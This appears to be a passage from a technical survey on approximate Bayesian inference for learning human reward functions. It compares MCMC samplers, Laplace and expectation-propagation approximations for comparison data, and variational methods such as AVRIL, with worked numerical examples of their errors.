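If the formula for the posterior is smooth, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo can use its slope to propose distant moves. Random jumps are inefficient because the walk rejects most large ones, and small ones barely change the reward function. Hamiltonian sampling treats the current point as a ball on a surface that is low where the posterior is high. It gives the ball a random push, follows its path, and proposes the point where it ends up. The computer approximates this path with short straight steps, which introduces numerical error. *From Continuous Dynamics to Practical Gradient-Based Samplers*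 (Chok, 2026) explains that the accept step compensates for this error with extra rejections, so the long-run distribution stays correct.

The length of the path matters even without numerical error. For a standard Gaussian, Chok shows that a ball starting at x with a random push p is at x cos T + p sin T after time T. At T = π/2 the new point is p, which is an independent draw, but at T = π it is −x, so the walk only alternates between x and −x. The No-U-Turn Sampler, which Bajgar and colleagues used, chooses the path length automatically.

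They compared the algorithms on square grids, measuring the seconds needed to produce information worth one independent draw.

| Algorithm | 9 states | 36 states | 144 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyWalk | 0.86 | 9.0 | 246 |
| PolicyWalk with Hamiltonian sampling | 0.80 | 4.2 | 18.4 |
| ValueWalk | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.77 |

At 144 states, Hamiltonian sampling makes PolicyWalk 13 times faster, and switching to Q-values makes sampling another 24 times faster. On the smallest grid, the posteriors from PolicyWalk and ValueWalk did not differ significantly for any of the nine rewards, which is good evidence that both sampled the same distribution.

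### Starting points and correlated draws

The early part of a walk depends on where it began, so estimates that include it are biased toward the starting point. This error varies from run to run if each run starts at random, but if every run starts from the same default, such as a reward of zero everywhere, every principal's inferred preferences are biased toward that default. To reduce this error, researchers usually discard the early part of the walk, called the burn-in.

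Later draws are also correlated, because each one is a small change from the last. If successive draws have a correlation of ρ, which decays geometrically at longer gaps, then N draws estimate an average about as well as

N × (1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ)

independent ones. This number is the effective sample size. Correlation leaves the expected average unchanged once the walk has forgotten its start, but it makes the posterior look too narrow, because a short walk covers only part of it. The expected variance of the draws is too small by a fraction of one over the effective sample size. That is 20 percent if the sample is worth five independent draws and 0.2 percent if it is worth 500.

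*Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020) introduced Bayesian REX, an algorithm that learns to play Atari games from ranked demonstrations. Twelve demonstrations give 66 pairwise comparisons, and computing the Bradley–Terry likelihood of a comparison requires no planning. Brown and colleagues first trained a neural network to summarise each screen in 64 features, then froze it and sampled only the 64 weights that combine the features into a reward. Drawing 100,000 samples took about five minutes on a laptop. They estimate that a single draw would take more than ten hours with a likelihood based on the demonstrations themselves, which requires planning. Because the network is frozen, the posterior leaves out uncertainty about whether the features are right, which tends to make it too narrow.

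Their walk ran for 200,000 steps. They discarded the first 5,000 and kept every 20th of the rest, leaving 9,750 draws. If successive kept draws had a correlation of 0.9, these would be equivalent to about 513 independent draws (9,750 × 0.1/1.9). Treating all 9,750 as independent would then understate the sampling error by a factor of more than four.

The correlation between successive kept draws may be higher than the assumed 0.9. In most games, each proposal added noise with a standard deviation of 0.005 to every weight and rescaled the weights to length one, which turns the weight vector by about 0.04 radians. If the posterior were flat, the walk would accept every proposal, successive kept draws would have a correlation of 0.98, and the whole run would be equivalent to about 77 independent draws. Even then, discarding the first 5,000 steps would be enough, since only about two percent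 of the starting point's influence would remain. A real posterior is narrower, which lowers the correlation, but it also causes rejections, which raise it.

This matters most for the tails of the posterior. Brown and colleagues judged policies partly by the 5th percentile of their predicted return. In the game Beam Rider, a policy that did nothing had the highest average predicted return, 102.5, compared with 57.6 for the strongest trained policy, because it survived for a very long time. Its 5th percentile was −1,557, which showed that it was risky, and its true score was zero. A sample equivalent to 513 independent draws has only about 26 below the 5th percentile, and one equivalent to 77 has about four. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds are safe only if the Markov chain explores the posterior quickly.

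### Two explanations and a short walk

Ramachandran and Amir expected the posterior to have several separate peaks. In one of their examples, an expert keeps returning to a state that leads at random to itself or to one of two others, and the reward could be in any of the three. Bajgar and colleagues found a similar ambiguity in their smallest grid, where the expert might head for the exit because the exit is rewarding or because everywhere else is unpleasant.

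Suppose a principal always walks home along a street with a bakery and a bookshop. A robot considers three explanations: the principal likes the bakery, likes the bookshop, or likes both a little. The prior favours strong single interests, so the posterior weights are 1,000 for the bakery, 1,000 for the bookshop and 1 for both. The Markov chain can move between the bakery and the bookshop only through "both". Starting from the bakery, it proposes "both" on half of its steps and accepts one in a thousand of these proposals. From "both", it is equally likely to move to the bookshop or back to the bakery, so a crossing takes about 4,000 steps on average.

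A run of 400 steps that starts at the bakery has about a 90 percent chance of never reaching the bookshop. In that case, its samples suggest that the principal almost certainly likes the bakery, although the exact posterior gives even odds. A run of 200,000 steps crosses about 50 times, and its estimate of the odds is typically off by seven percentage points. Hamiltonian sampling is of limited help here because, with two Gaussian-shaped peaks in one dimension and a dip of the same depth between them, only about one push in a thousand has enough energy to cross.

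A Markov chain that gets stuck understates the uncertainty about the reward function and tends to sample the explanation nearest its starting point. With random starts, different runs settle on different explanations, so comparing them can expose the problem. If every run starts at the same default, they may all settle on the same wrong explanation, and this may happen for every principal who behaves ambiguously.

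The same thing can happen when the walk has to sort people into groups. Katupilla and Lakshminath (2026), in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling*, pooled 20 demonstrations from two simulated experts with different preferences, without telling the algorithm how many experts there were. They used a Gibbs sampler, which updates one part of the unknown at a time while holding the rest fixed. It reassigns each demonstration to an existing group or a new one, then adjusts each group's reward weights with a Metropolis–Hastings step. They scored the groupings with an index that is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for a random one. After 300 sweeps through the data, the sampler had found three groups and scored 0.46 at each of three settings of the prior. After 500 sweeps, it had found the correct two groups and scored 1. Anyone who stopped at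 300 could have mistaken the agreement between settings for reliability.

To save time, they also split the demonstrations among several processors and merged the results after each sweep. The merge treated two groups as the same only if their weights agreed to within a millionth, but each processor had adjusted its weights independently, so the merge counted copies of one group as different groups. In runs of 100 sweeps, the score fell from 0.80 with one processor to 0.14 with eight and 0.04 with sixteen, where the algorithm reported 16 to 18 groups. This error always makes the algorithm overestimate how many kinds of people there are. Katupilla and Lakshminath suggest fixing it by having a single process update all the weights.

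They also argue that each processor's reward inference stayed accurate, because the error in the weights hardly changed. But the error was large to begin with, at 1.36 in the run that grouped the experts perfectly. For weight vectors of length one, that is an angle of about 85 degrees from the true weights. Some of this error may be due to ambiguity, since the test grid contained no blue objects and so couldn't reveal one expert's liking for blue.

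### Errors that longer runs do not remove

A longer walk reduces all the sampling errors described so far except the faulty merge. It does not correct the error from an inexact planner, which makes the accept step compare the wrong probabilities, so the walk converges to the wrong posterior.

Katupilla and Lakshminath stopped their planner after 100 rounds, which in effect limits it to rewards within 100 steps. With their discount of 0.95, later rewards carry only 0.6 percent of the total weight, so little is lost. With a discount of 0.99, they would carry 37 percent. Suppose a principal takes a path that leads, after ten steps, to a place with a steady reward. At a discount of 0.99, the planner would count only 60 percent of that place's true value, and the inferred reward would have to be about 1.7 times too large to explain the choice. Stopping the planner too early therefore exaggerates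 how much people care about lasting, distant benefits, unless those benefits lie entirely beyond its horizon, in which case they aren't counted at all.

Planning is harder still when several people act together, because each person's best action depends on what the others do. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) infers both what people want for themselves and how much they care about each other. Its direct method recomputes an equilibrium, in which everyone responds noisily to everyone else, for each reward function it considers. In simulated four-player games, this method became less accurate as it received more demonstrations. More data should improve an exact posterior on average if the prior and human model are right, so the decline suggests a computational problem. The paper's explanation is that equilibria become harder to fit. In a kitchen task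 with 3,420 states, the direct method required too much computation to run.

That paper uses a form of Langevin sampling, which moves a short distance up the slope of the log posterior and adds random noise. In its usual form it has no accept step. For a standard Gaussian posterior and a step size h, the basic version of the update is

x′ = (1 − h) × x + √(2h) × ξ

where ξ is a fresh standard Gaussian draw. Once the walk has settled, its variance V must be the same before and after a step, so V = (1 − h)² × V + 2h, which gives

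V = 1 / (1 − h/2)

The correct variance is 1, so the sampled posterior is always too wide. At h = 0.1 the variance is about 5 percent too large, and at h = 1 it is double the correct value. Stochastic-gradient versions estimate the slope from a random part of the data, which adds noise and widens the posterior further.

*Scalable Monte Carlo for Bayesian Learning* (2024) notes that, at a fixed budget, smaller steps reduce the bias but make estimates more variable. In the Gaussian example, successive draws have a correlation of 1 − h. At h = 0.01 the excess variance is only half a percent, but it takes about 200 draws to provide as much information as one independent draw.

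The error is largest for the preferences that feedback has determined best. *Rapid Convergence of the Unadjusted Langevin Algorithm* (2019) gives the limit for a Gaussian, where a true variance of σ² becomes σ²/(1 − h/(2σ²)) with step size h. With h = 0.1, a variance of 1 becomes 1.05, but a variance of 0.1 becomes 0.2. If feedback keeps arriving and the step size stays fixed, σ² eventually falls to h/2 and the chain no longer converges. The mean stays correct in the Gaussian case, as the derivation in *Sampling as optimization in the space of measures* (2018) implies, but it can shift when the posterior is skewed.

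One correction that adds little computation is to average each step's noise with the previous step's. Chok reports that this scheme is far more accurate at the same step size. With this change, the calculation above gives a variance of exactly 1 for a standard Gaussian. The bias may also matter less in large problems than standard theory implies. That theory requires steps to shrink as the number of dimensions grows, but *Convergence of Unadjusted Langevin in High Dimensions* (2024) shows that larger steps can suffice when only a few dimensions matter for the question being asked.

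### Borrowing the likelihood from other people

Kernel density Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning (*KD-BIRL*, Mandyam, Li and colleagues, 2023) avoids planning by using data from people whose reward functions are already known. It estimates the probability of an action under a candidate reward function from how often people with similar reward functions took similar actions. A setting called the bandwidth determines how similar they have to be. A wide bandwidth blends the behaviour of people who want different things, so different candidates give similar predictions and the posterior is too wide.

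Mandyam and colleagues proved that the estimated likelihood converges to the true one as demonstrations from known reward functions accumulate, provided that those functions cover the whole range of possibilities. In practice they had only a few, such as three for a 5-by-5 grid with 25 unknown rewards. The average inferred reward function there still led to the correct corner, but it was wrong in some other states.

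They attribute this to the difficulty of estimating 25 rewards at once, and their formula shows why this is difficult. With the Gaussian kernels and straight-line distances they chose, a candidate's likelihood depends only on how much closer it is to one known reward function than to another. Three known reward functions can therefore provide information about at most two of the 25 dimensions, and the prior determines the rest. More demonstrations from the same three sources would not change this. In a simulated sepsis treatment task, they reduced the reward to three weights and had four known reward functions, the minimum needed to provide information about all three. With fewer than 1,000 demonstration samples for the new task, their method led to better policies than a variational method.

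### What eventual correctness is worth

A walk is guaranteed to reach the exact posterior eventually, but the guarantee doesn't limit how long this takes. Ramachandran and Amir proved that the number of steps PolicyWalk needs grows only with the square of the number of states N, but they assumed a uniform prior and rewards no larger than about 1/N. Shrinking the rewards to meet this limit without raising β weakens the evidence, because it is equivalent to assuming a noisier principal, although they argue that the limit is harmless because one can scale the rewards up afterwards. The proof's bound also contains a constant that can be enormous. It is e⁴⁰, or more than 10¹⁷, when β is 1, the discount is 0.9 and rewards go up to 1/N. Real walks may be far quicker than the bound guarantees.

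The proof also does not cover the priors that Ramachandran and Amir recommend for many real tasks, where most states have little reward and a few have a lot. Such priors can separate the explanations into distinct peaks, as in the bakery example.

In practice, inference often relies on few samples. *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) restarts its sampler after every new demonstration, runs 100 warm-up steps, collects 200 draws, and generally keeps 50 of them. Even 50 independent draws would have a 36 percent chance of missing every reward function in a group with a total posterior probability of 2 percent. That risk may be acceptable when choosing the next question, but it makes the draws a weak basis for showing that a policy is close to optimal with high posterior probability, as Bajgar, Gould and colleagues aim to do in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning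 with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

The time each step takes limits how much running longer chains can help. At its speed on the 144-state grid, PolicyWalk would need 34 hours to produce 500 effective draws, compared with about six minutes for ValueWalk. On three standard control tasks, such as landing a simulated spacecraft, ValueWalk took between 2 and 19 hours, while a variational method finished in 1 to 5 minutes. If each proposal in an Atari game needed ten hours of planning, Bayesian REX's 200,000 steps would take more than two centuries.

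In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar and colleagues judge that earlier Bayesian methods generally worked only for finite tasks or for continuous ones with a few dimensions. Bayesian REX reached Atari by switching to ranked demonstrations and sampling only the last layer of a network. On small grids, however, two ranked demonstrations led to a loss of 1.78, against 0.04 for the standard Bayesian method with two optimal demonstrations. The two methods were about equal from ten demonstrations onwards. For larger problems, sampling remains most useful for producing reference posteriors on small tasks, which researchers can use to check faster methods.

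## Gaussian approximations to preferences learned from comparisons

Sampling is slow because it explores the posterior one point at a time. Approximating the posterior with a Gaussian takes less computation because it requires only a mean and a covariance. When the feedback consists of comparisons, this approximation errs in a consistent direction, because a symmetric Gaussian can't match the skewed posterior that a comparison produces. In one widely used model, the exact posterior has a known formula, so researchers can measure the error directly.

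### Why a comparison leaves a lopsided posterior

Suppose a principal picks option A over option B, and let d be the reward of A minus the reward of B. If the principal never made mistakes, this choice would rule out every negative value of d but set no upper limit. Benavoli and Azzimonti (2026), in *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes*, draw the remaining possibilities as a half-space, which is everything on one side of a diagonal line on a graph with the two rewards as axes. Noise in the principal's choices blurs this boundary, but d still has no upper limit.

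The widely used model combines two assumptions. The prior is a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions in which the rewards of any finite set of options are jointly Gaussian and similar options tend to have similar rewards. The human model is the probit model:

P(A over B | r) = Φ(d)

Here Φ(d) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than d. The curve is close to Bradley–Terry's but comes from Gaussian rather than Gumbel noise. Rewards are scaled so that the noise in a comparison has a standard deviation of 1.

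For years researchers approximated the posterior in this model. Then Benavoli, Azzimonti and Piga (2021), in *Preferential Bayesian optimisation with Skew Gaussian Processes*, proved that the exact posterior is a skew Gaussian process, a generalisation of the Gaussian process that allows asymmetry. The result also covers options the principal has never compared, so the skewed distributions of their predicted rewards can be described exactly.

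Their construction shows where the asymmetry comes from. Suppose the prior for d has mean 0 and standard deviation s. After the principal picks A, the exact posterior for d is the distribution of

d = s²/(1 + s²) × t + u

Here t is the noisy difference the principal acted on, which must have been positive because they chose A. It follows a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1 + s², with the values below zero cut off. The other part, u, follows an ordinary Gaussian with mean 0 and variance s²/(1 + s²). The cut-off in t makes the posterior's upper tail longer than its lower tail.

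### The Laplace approximation

The Laplace approximation replaces the posterior with a Gaussian centred on its peak. For one comparison it works as follows.

1. Take the logarithm of the posterior, ignoring constants: L(d) = log Φ(d) − d²/(2s²).
2. Find the peak, where the slope is zero. This is the d for which φ(d)/Φ(d) = d/s², where φ is the standard normal density.
3. Measure the curvature at the peak. If h is the value of φ(d)/Φ(d) there, the variance is 1/(1/s² + h × (d + h)).
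4. Use a Gaussian with the peak as its mean and this variance.

With many options, d becomes a list of rewards and the variance becomes a matrix. Finding the peak is then a standard optimisation problem with a single solution, which makes the method fast.

Suppose s is 3. The exact posterior mean for the strength of the preference for A is √(2/π) × s²/√(1 + s²), or 2.27, and the exact probability that the principal prefers B despite choosing A is 1/2 − arctan(s)/π, or 10 percent. The Laplace approximation gives a mean of 1.42, which is more than a third too low, and a probability of 20 percent, which is twice the exact value. It also predicts that the principal would choose A again 77 percent of the time, instead of 86 percent. *Towards Practical Preferential Bayesian Optimization with Skew Gaussian Processes* (2023) also found that Gaussian approximations can predict the outcomes of comparisons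 inaccurately.

The approximation is also too narrow, with a standard deviation of 1.67 compared with the exact 1.96. Its 95 percent interval runs from −1.85 to 4.69, while the exact one runs from −0.88 to 6.72. If principals' true differences follow the prior, the Laplace interval contains the true difference only 88 percent of the time, and when it misses, the true difference is nearly always above the interval.

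The error is much smaller when s is 1. The exact mean is then 0.56 and the Laplace mean is 0.51, because the prior already makes large differences improbable and little probability remains on the open side. *DT-PBO* shows that the answer depends on the noise and prior variances only through their ratio, so it depends on how strong preferences are under the prior relative to the noise in people's choices.

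### Expectation propagation

Expectation propagation also produces a Gaussian, but it matches the posterior's mean and variance, whereas Laplace matches the peak and curvature. It approximates the likelihood of each comparison with a separate Gaussian and refines these Gaussians in turn. *Multiple Kernel Learning and Automatic Subspace Relevance Determination for High-dimensional Neuroimaging Data* (2017) calls Laplace a local method, because it uses the posterior's properties at a single point, and warns that it can badly underestimate the mean when the peak is far from the mean.

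1. Start with stand-ins that carry no information, so the current approximation is the prior.
2. Remove one comparison's stand-in from the current approximation. Suppose this leaves a Gaussian for that comparison's d with mean m and variance v.
3. Multiply this Gaussian by the comparison's real likelihood, Φ(d). The result is skewed, but its mean and variance have simple formulas. With z = m/√(1 + v), the mean is m + v × φ(z)/(Φ(z) × √(1 + v)).
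4. Choose a new stand-in that gives the approximation this mean and variance.
5. Repeat for every comparison until the stand-ins stop changing.

The method finishes in one pass when there is only one comparison, and the mean and variance it computes are exact. Its results are usually approximate with more comparisons, because each update treats the other comparisons as Gaussian.

The table shows the one-comparison case for three priors. Expectation propagation is missing from the columns for the mean because its mean is exact.

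| Prior standard deviation | Exact mean | Laplace mean | Exact chance of reversal | Laplace | Expectation propagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 25.0% | 26.7% | 24.7% |
| 3 | 2.27 | 1.42 | 10.2% | 19.7% | 12.3% |
| 10 | 7.94 | 2.38 | 3.2% | 26.9% | 9.6% |

The Laplace mean hardly grows as the prior widens. Φ(d) is nearly flat once the difference d exceeds about two, so even a weak prior keeps the posterior's peak from moving to much larger d. The exact mean keeps growing because a wide prior puts most of its probability on strong preferences.

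Expectation propagation is much more accurate, but it still fits a symmetric curve to a skewed posterior. With a prior standard deviation of 10, it overestimates the probability that the preference is reversed by a factor of three, even though its mean and variance are exactly right. This happens because a Gaussian wide enough to cover the long upper tail extends equally far below the mean.

### Tests against the exact posterior

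To isolate the effect of the approximation, Benavoli and colleagues gave Laplace and the exact method the same prior and the same seven comparisons. The options were points x on a line, and the simulated principal preferred points with a higher value of cos(5x) + exp(−x²/2), which is greatest at x = 0. At x = 0.19, Laplace greatly underestimated both the mean reward and the range of plausible rewards. This point is almost the same as x = 0.18, which had won both of its comparisons, so nothing in the data limited how good it could be. (The prior variance printed in the paper, 0.02, must be on a different scale from the paper's own formulas, under which so small a variance would leave almost no skew.)

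The error also affects which option an algorithm tries next. Preferential Bayesian optimisation searches for a person's favourite option by repeatedly comparing the best one found so far with a promising challenger. One common rule picks the challenger with the highest upper credible bound, the top of the 95 percent interval for its advantage over the current best. In a four-step demonstration, the exact posterior and the Laplace approximation gave nearly the same first challenger. On the second step, the exact posterior gave a challenger very close to the true maximum, while the Laplace approximation gave one at the edge of the search range.

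The one-comparison example suggests why. With a prior standard deviation of 3, the interval for the losing option's advantage over the winner has an upper end of 0.88 when computed exactly and 1.85 under the Laplace approximation. The approximation underrates the current best option, so weak challengers look more promising than they should.

Benavoli and colleagues ran this search 20 times, starting from ten random comparisons and running for 100 steps. They held the prior's settings fixed and tried three kinds of rule for choosing challengers. The exact method did better with all of them, though the gap was smaller for a rule that picks challengers by drawing a random reward function from the posterior. This is strong evidence that the approximation itself slows the search, at least for this function.

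The exact method also did better on all six standard benchmark functions tested, which had up to six dimensions, again with 20 repeats. This evidence is weaker, because each method chose its own prior settings. The exact method's settings also came from a rough criterion, a lower bound on the probability of all the comparisons. To calculate it, the method splits the comparisons into blocks of 30, adds up the blocks' probabilities and subtracts one less than the number of blocks. But under a prior centred on zero, reversing every answer gives an equally probable set of answers, so no block can have a probability above one half. With two or more blocks, the bound is therefore never above zero, so it can still rank settings but can't show how probable the data are.

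A companion paper, *A unified framework for closed-form nonparametric regression, classification, preference and mixed problems* (Benavoli, Azzimonti and Piga, 2020), tested Laplace, expectation propagation and the exact method on 45 comparisons between 25 points, with identical prior settings. Neither Laplace nor expectation propagation reproduced the skewed posterior. Across the paper's examples, Laplace tended to understate the uncertainty and expectation propagation to overstate it. The exact method also beat both in 20 repeated searches on each of six functions, although each method again chose its own settings.

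The differences shrank when the algorithm could also measure the function's value directly on every fourth step. A numerical measurement limits the value from both sides, and the three methods would give the same posterior if all the data were numerical measurements.

### The case for Gaussian methods

Gaussian methods remain common because they are simple and usually fast. *DT-PBO* (2025), which models preferences with a decision tree, uses Laplace for its "computational simplicity". Developers also apply Laplace to neural reward models. *Efficient Controller Learning from Human Preferences and Numerical Data* (2026) lists both Laplace and sampling as options. Some methods don't search for the posterior's peak at all. *Scalable Bayesian Preference Learning for Crowds* (2019) replaces the curve Φ with its tangent line at the current estimate and treats the noise as Gaussian. The posterior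 is then also Gaussian, so each update has a closed form.

*Bayesian Modeling with Gaussian Processes using the GPstuff Toolbox* (2012) describes the usual trade-off between accuracy and speed. For yes-or-no data, MCMC is the most accurate method, followed by expectation propagation and then Laplace, and the order is reversed for speed. For count data, the toolbox's developers found that both Gaussian methods work practically as well as MCMC.

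Exact methods have since weakened the speed argument for Gaussian approximations. The formula for the skewed posterior lets a sampler draw from it without rejecting any proposals. In timing tests on classification problems with 1,000 to 4,500 data points, Benavoli and colleagues found that Laplace was still the fastest, but the exact sampler became faster than expectation propagation at about 2,200 points. In their earlier optimisation benchmarks, the exact method took less time than Laplace. The sampler is a Markov chain, so its averages contain some sampling error.

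A rough posterior can also be good enough for the task. In *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020) taught a robot to play a version of mini-golf by asking people which of two shots they preferred. They modelled the reward as a Gaussian process over the shot's speed and angle, and chose the Laplace approximation because it is fast to compute. Ten people each assigned scores to eight targets, which the robot couldn't see. After 15 questions chosen to be informative, the model correctly predicted 74 percent of their answers to new questions, compared with 62 percent for a model that assumed the reward was linear in speed and angle. People rated its final shot 6.9 out of 9 and the linear model's 3.4.

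The study shows that a flexible reward function with an approximate posterior can beat a rigid one. It is weak evidence about the approximation, because Bıyık and colleagues didn't compare the approximate posterior with the exact one. Accuracy also depends only on which of two shots has the higher predicted reward, so a method that understates every preference by a third would be equally accurate.

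### When more comparisons help

The main theoretical defence of Gaussian methods is that the skew fades as data accumulate. By the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, the posterior approaches a Gaussian under suitable conditions. In *Skewed Bernstein-von Mises theorem and skew-modal approximations*, Durante, Pozza and Szabo (2023) show that with a fixed number of unknowns, the Laplace error shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the amount of data, so halving the error takes about four times as much data. They also derive a skewed alternative whose error shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the amount of data. It multiplies the Gaussian by a smooth curve that moves probability from one side of the peak to the other.

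This defence works when the principal's choices limit d from both above and below. Suppose the prior standard deviation is 3 and the principal compares the same two options ten times, picking A eight times, which sets a lower limit on d, and B twice, which sets an upper limit. The exact mean for d is 0.86 and the Laplace mean is 0.82, an error of only 5 percent.

If the principal picks A all ten times, the exact mean is 3.37 but the Laplace mean is 2.34. The error is still 30 percent, not much less than after one comparison, because none of the answers limits how large the difference could be. The exact chance that the principal prefers B is about 0.005 percent, while the Laplace approximation gives 2.3 percent. Under this prior, about 61 percent of pairs would produce ten identical answers. If the true difference is 4, the principal would choose B only about once in 32,000 comparisons, so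 the skew could persist through any realistic number of comparisons.

The Laplace approximation shrinks clear preferences more than doubtful ones, which is worse than shrinking them all by the same proportion because it changes their relative importance. The unanimous preference is 3.9 times as strong as the one with eight votes to two under the exact posterior, but only 2.8 times as strong under Laplace. A system that weighs preferences against each other would therefore give too little weight to the principal's strongest ones.

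The theory also assumes that the data grow much faster than the number of unknowns. Durante and colleagues found clear errors in the Gaussian estimate of the mean in a clinical study with 27 observations and three unknowns, and again in a study with 333 observations and about 2.5 observations per unknown. Preference learning can easily have this few observations per unknown, because each new option adds an unknown reward. A hundred comparisons give a lot of information about the difference between two options, but little about each option when spread over eighty. A Gaussian process also has no fixed number of unknowns, and Durante and colleagues note that the theorem doesn't hold in general for such models.

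The skew never fades if the human model assumes that people make no mistakes. Each comparison then cuts the prior off at a sharp boundary, and asking the same question again adds nothing. With a prior standard deviation of 3, the posterior for d after one or a thousand identical answers has a mean of 2.39, but its peak is at the boundary, d = 0. A Gaussian centred there would imply that the two options are equally good. For this model, Benavoli and Azzimonti sample from the posterior and use the Laplace approximation only to choose the prior's settings, after replacing the sharp boundary with a smooth curve.

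## Variational inference and collapsed uncertainty

Variational inference turns finding a posterior into an optimisation problem. The designer chooses a family of simple distributions, such as Gaussians, and an algorithm finds the member closest to the exact posterior. This is usually much faster than sampling and works well with neural networks, so researchers have used it in tasks far too large for a Markov chain. But running the algorithm for longer can't make the answer exact if the family doesn't contain the exact posterior. Minimising the usual measure of closeness also tends to produce distributions that are too narrow.

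### The evidence lower bound

That measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For an approximation q and the exact posterior p, it is

KL(q || p) = E_q[log q(r) − log p(r)]

where E_q is the average over reward functions r drawn from q. The divergence is zero if q and p are identical and positive otherwise. An algorithm can't compute it directly, because p contains P(D), the sum over all reward functions. Substituting Bayes' rule separates that sum from the rest:

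KL(q || p) = log P(D) − { E_q[log P(D | r)] − KL(q || prior) }

Since log P(D) is the same for every q, the algorithm can minimise the divergence by maximising the expression in braces. This expression is called the evidence lower bound because statisticians call P(D) the evidence and the expression can never exceed log P(D). *Variational Inference* (Blei, Kucukelbir and McAuliffe, 2016) describes it as the usual balance between likelihood and prior. The first term favours reward functions that explain the feedback, and the second keeps q close to the prior.

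In the train example, log P(D) is −1.35. If the family allowed only complete certainty in one candidate, the best choice would be Calm, with a bound of log 0.485 − log 3, or −1.82. The gap of 0.47 is the divergence from the exact posterior. In a large problem, the algorithm would compute only the −1.82 and could not determine how much of it was due to a poor approximation.

### Why the fit is too narrow

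The divergence is an average over q, so it penalizes the two kinds of mistake very differently. Where q gives probability to reward functions that the posterior almost rules out, log q − log p is very large. Reward functions that q leaves out don't enter the average, even if they are likely under the posterior.

For the principal who walks home past a bakery and a bookshop, the posterior might have two equal Gaussian peaks, at −5 for the bakery and 5 for the bookshop, each with a standard deviation of 1. A Gaussian that covers only one peak diverges from the posterior by log 2, or 0.69. The best Gaussian centred between the peaks diverges by 3.3, because much of its probability falls where the posterior has almost none. The algorithm therefore drops one explanation, and its starting point determines which. If the peaks are unequal, it can settle on an explanation that has only a tenth of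 the posterior probability.

Reversing the divergence to KL(p || q) instead penalises the approximation q for giving low probability to values that are likely under the posterior p. The best Gaussian then has the same mean and variance as the posterior. But computing these requires averages over the exact posterior, which is unknown. Expectation propagation avoids this by updating the approximation one comparison at a time.

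Blei and colleagues accept that variational inference generally underestimates variance, but note that this often does not make its predictions worse. They also suggest it may do better than general-purpose samplers on some posteriors with many peaks. An overly narrow posterior does more harm when a system uses its width, for example to avoid risks, choose questions or decide when to defer to a person.

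### What an independence assumption removes

Many variational methods treat the unknowns as independent, which greatly reduces computation. Margossian and Saul (2023) showed in *The Shrinkage-Delinkage Trade-off* that when the exact posterior is Gaussian, this approximation gives the correct means but underestimates the variances whenever the unknowns are correlated.

With two unknowns the calculation is short. Suppose each has a variance of 1 and their correlation is r. If the approximation gives both a variance of v, the divergence is

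KL(q || p) = v/(1 − r²) − log v + ½ log(1 − r²) − 1

Its slope is zero at v = 1 − r², which is the variance of one unknown when the other is known. At r = 0.9 the variance is 0.19, so only 44 percent of the true standard deviation remains. An interval that should contain the truth 90 percent of the time would contain it only 53 percent.

The approximation is not too narrow for every question, however.

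| Quantity, at r = 0.9 | Exact standard deviation | Independent approximation |
|---|---|---|
| Either value alone | 1.00 | 0.44 |
| Sum of the two | 1.95 | 0.62 |
| Difference between them | 0.45 | 0.62 |

A system that only chooses between these two options needs to know the difference in how good they are, and it would be underconfident about that difference. It would also be overconfident about how good each option is, which matters when comparing either one with something else, such as doing nothing.

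The shrinkage grows with the number of unknowns. If many unknowns have correlations of 0.9 with each other, the estimated standard deviation of each falls to 32 percent of its true value. Margossian and Saul proved that the divergence per unknown still goes to zero in this case, so the objective can be almost perfect while the uncertainty about every unknown is badly wrong. In their tests on non-Gaussian posteriors, the estimated variances were too small on average but not in every case.

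Using a different divergence would change which quantity is wrong, but it wouldn't remove the error. Margossian, Pillaud-Vivien and Saul proved in *Variational Inference for Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) that an independent approximation of a correlated posterior can't match both the individual variances and the overall volume of the distribution. In the example, minimizing KL(q || p) makes the volume too small, while an approximation with the correct individual variances makes it too large.

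### Why values inferred from behaviour are correlated

Bajgar and colleagues point out that Q-values have the same ambiguity as Bradley–Terry scores, because demonstrations don't reveal a constant shared by all the actions in a state. So if one action turns out to be better than expected, the others probably are too.

Suppose two actions have independent priors with a standard deviation of 10, and demonstrations measure the difference between them with a standard error of 1. The exact posterior then has a correlation of 0.99 and a standard deviation of 7.1 for each action, while the independent approximation gives each a standard deviation of 1.0. Adding demonstrations widens this gap. The approximate uncertainty shrinks toward zero, but the exact uncertainty about each action stays near 7.1 because demonstrations don't measure the level the two actions share.

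Q-values along a path are also linked, since each one includes the discounted value of what comes next. If a robot is unsure how much the principal values a destination, it is also unsure about the value of every step leading there, and those values rise or fall together.

Rewards can be negatively correlated instead. The walk home suggests that the bakery and the bookshop are together worth a lot to the principal, so the more the principal likes one, the less they need to like the other. An independent approximation then overstates the uncertainty about the total reward and understates the uncertainty about the difference, which makes a robot overconfident about how the total is split between the two shops.

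### AVRIL and its single set of action values

The first variational method for this problem was Approximate Variational Reward Imitation Learning (AVRIL), which Chan and van der Schaar (2021), in *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, designed for settings such as intensive care, where an algorithm has only records of what doctors did. It trains two neural networks together. A reward encoder takes a state, or a state and an action, and outputs the mean and variance of a Gaussian for the reward there. A Q-network outputs a single estimate of each action's value. For each recorded step, training maximises

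log P(a | s, Q) − KL(q || prior) + λ × log q(Q(s, a) − γ × Q(s′, a′))

Here q is the encoder's Gaussian. The first term raises the probability of the demonstrated action a under the Boltzmann model, and the second keeps the reward near its prior. The last bracket contains the reward that the Q-values imply for that step. The last term pushes the encoder to assign this reward high probability, and the constraint weight λ sets how strongly.

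AVRIL's crucial approximation is to use one Q-network, with a single set of Q-values, for the whole distribution q over reward functions. To compute the true lower bound, the algorithm would need separate Q-values for each reward function drawn from q and would average over them. Using a single set avoids solving a planning problem for each draw, but Chan and van der Schaar call this step "theoretically suspect".

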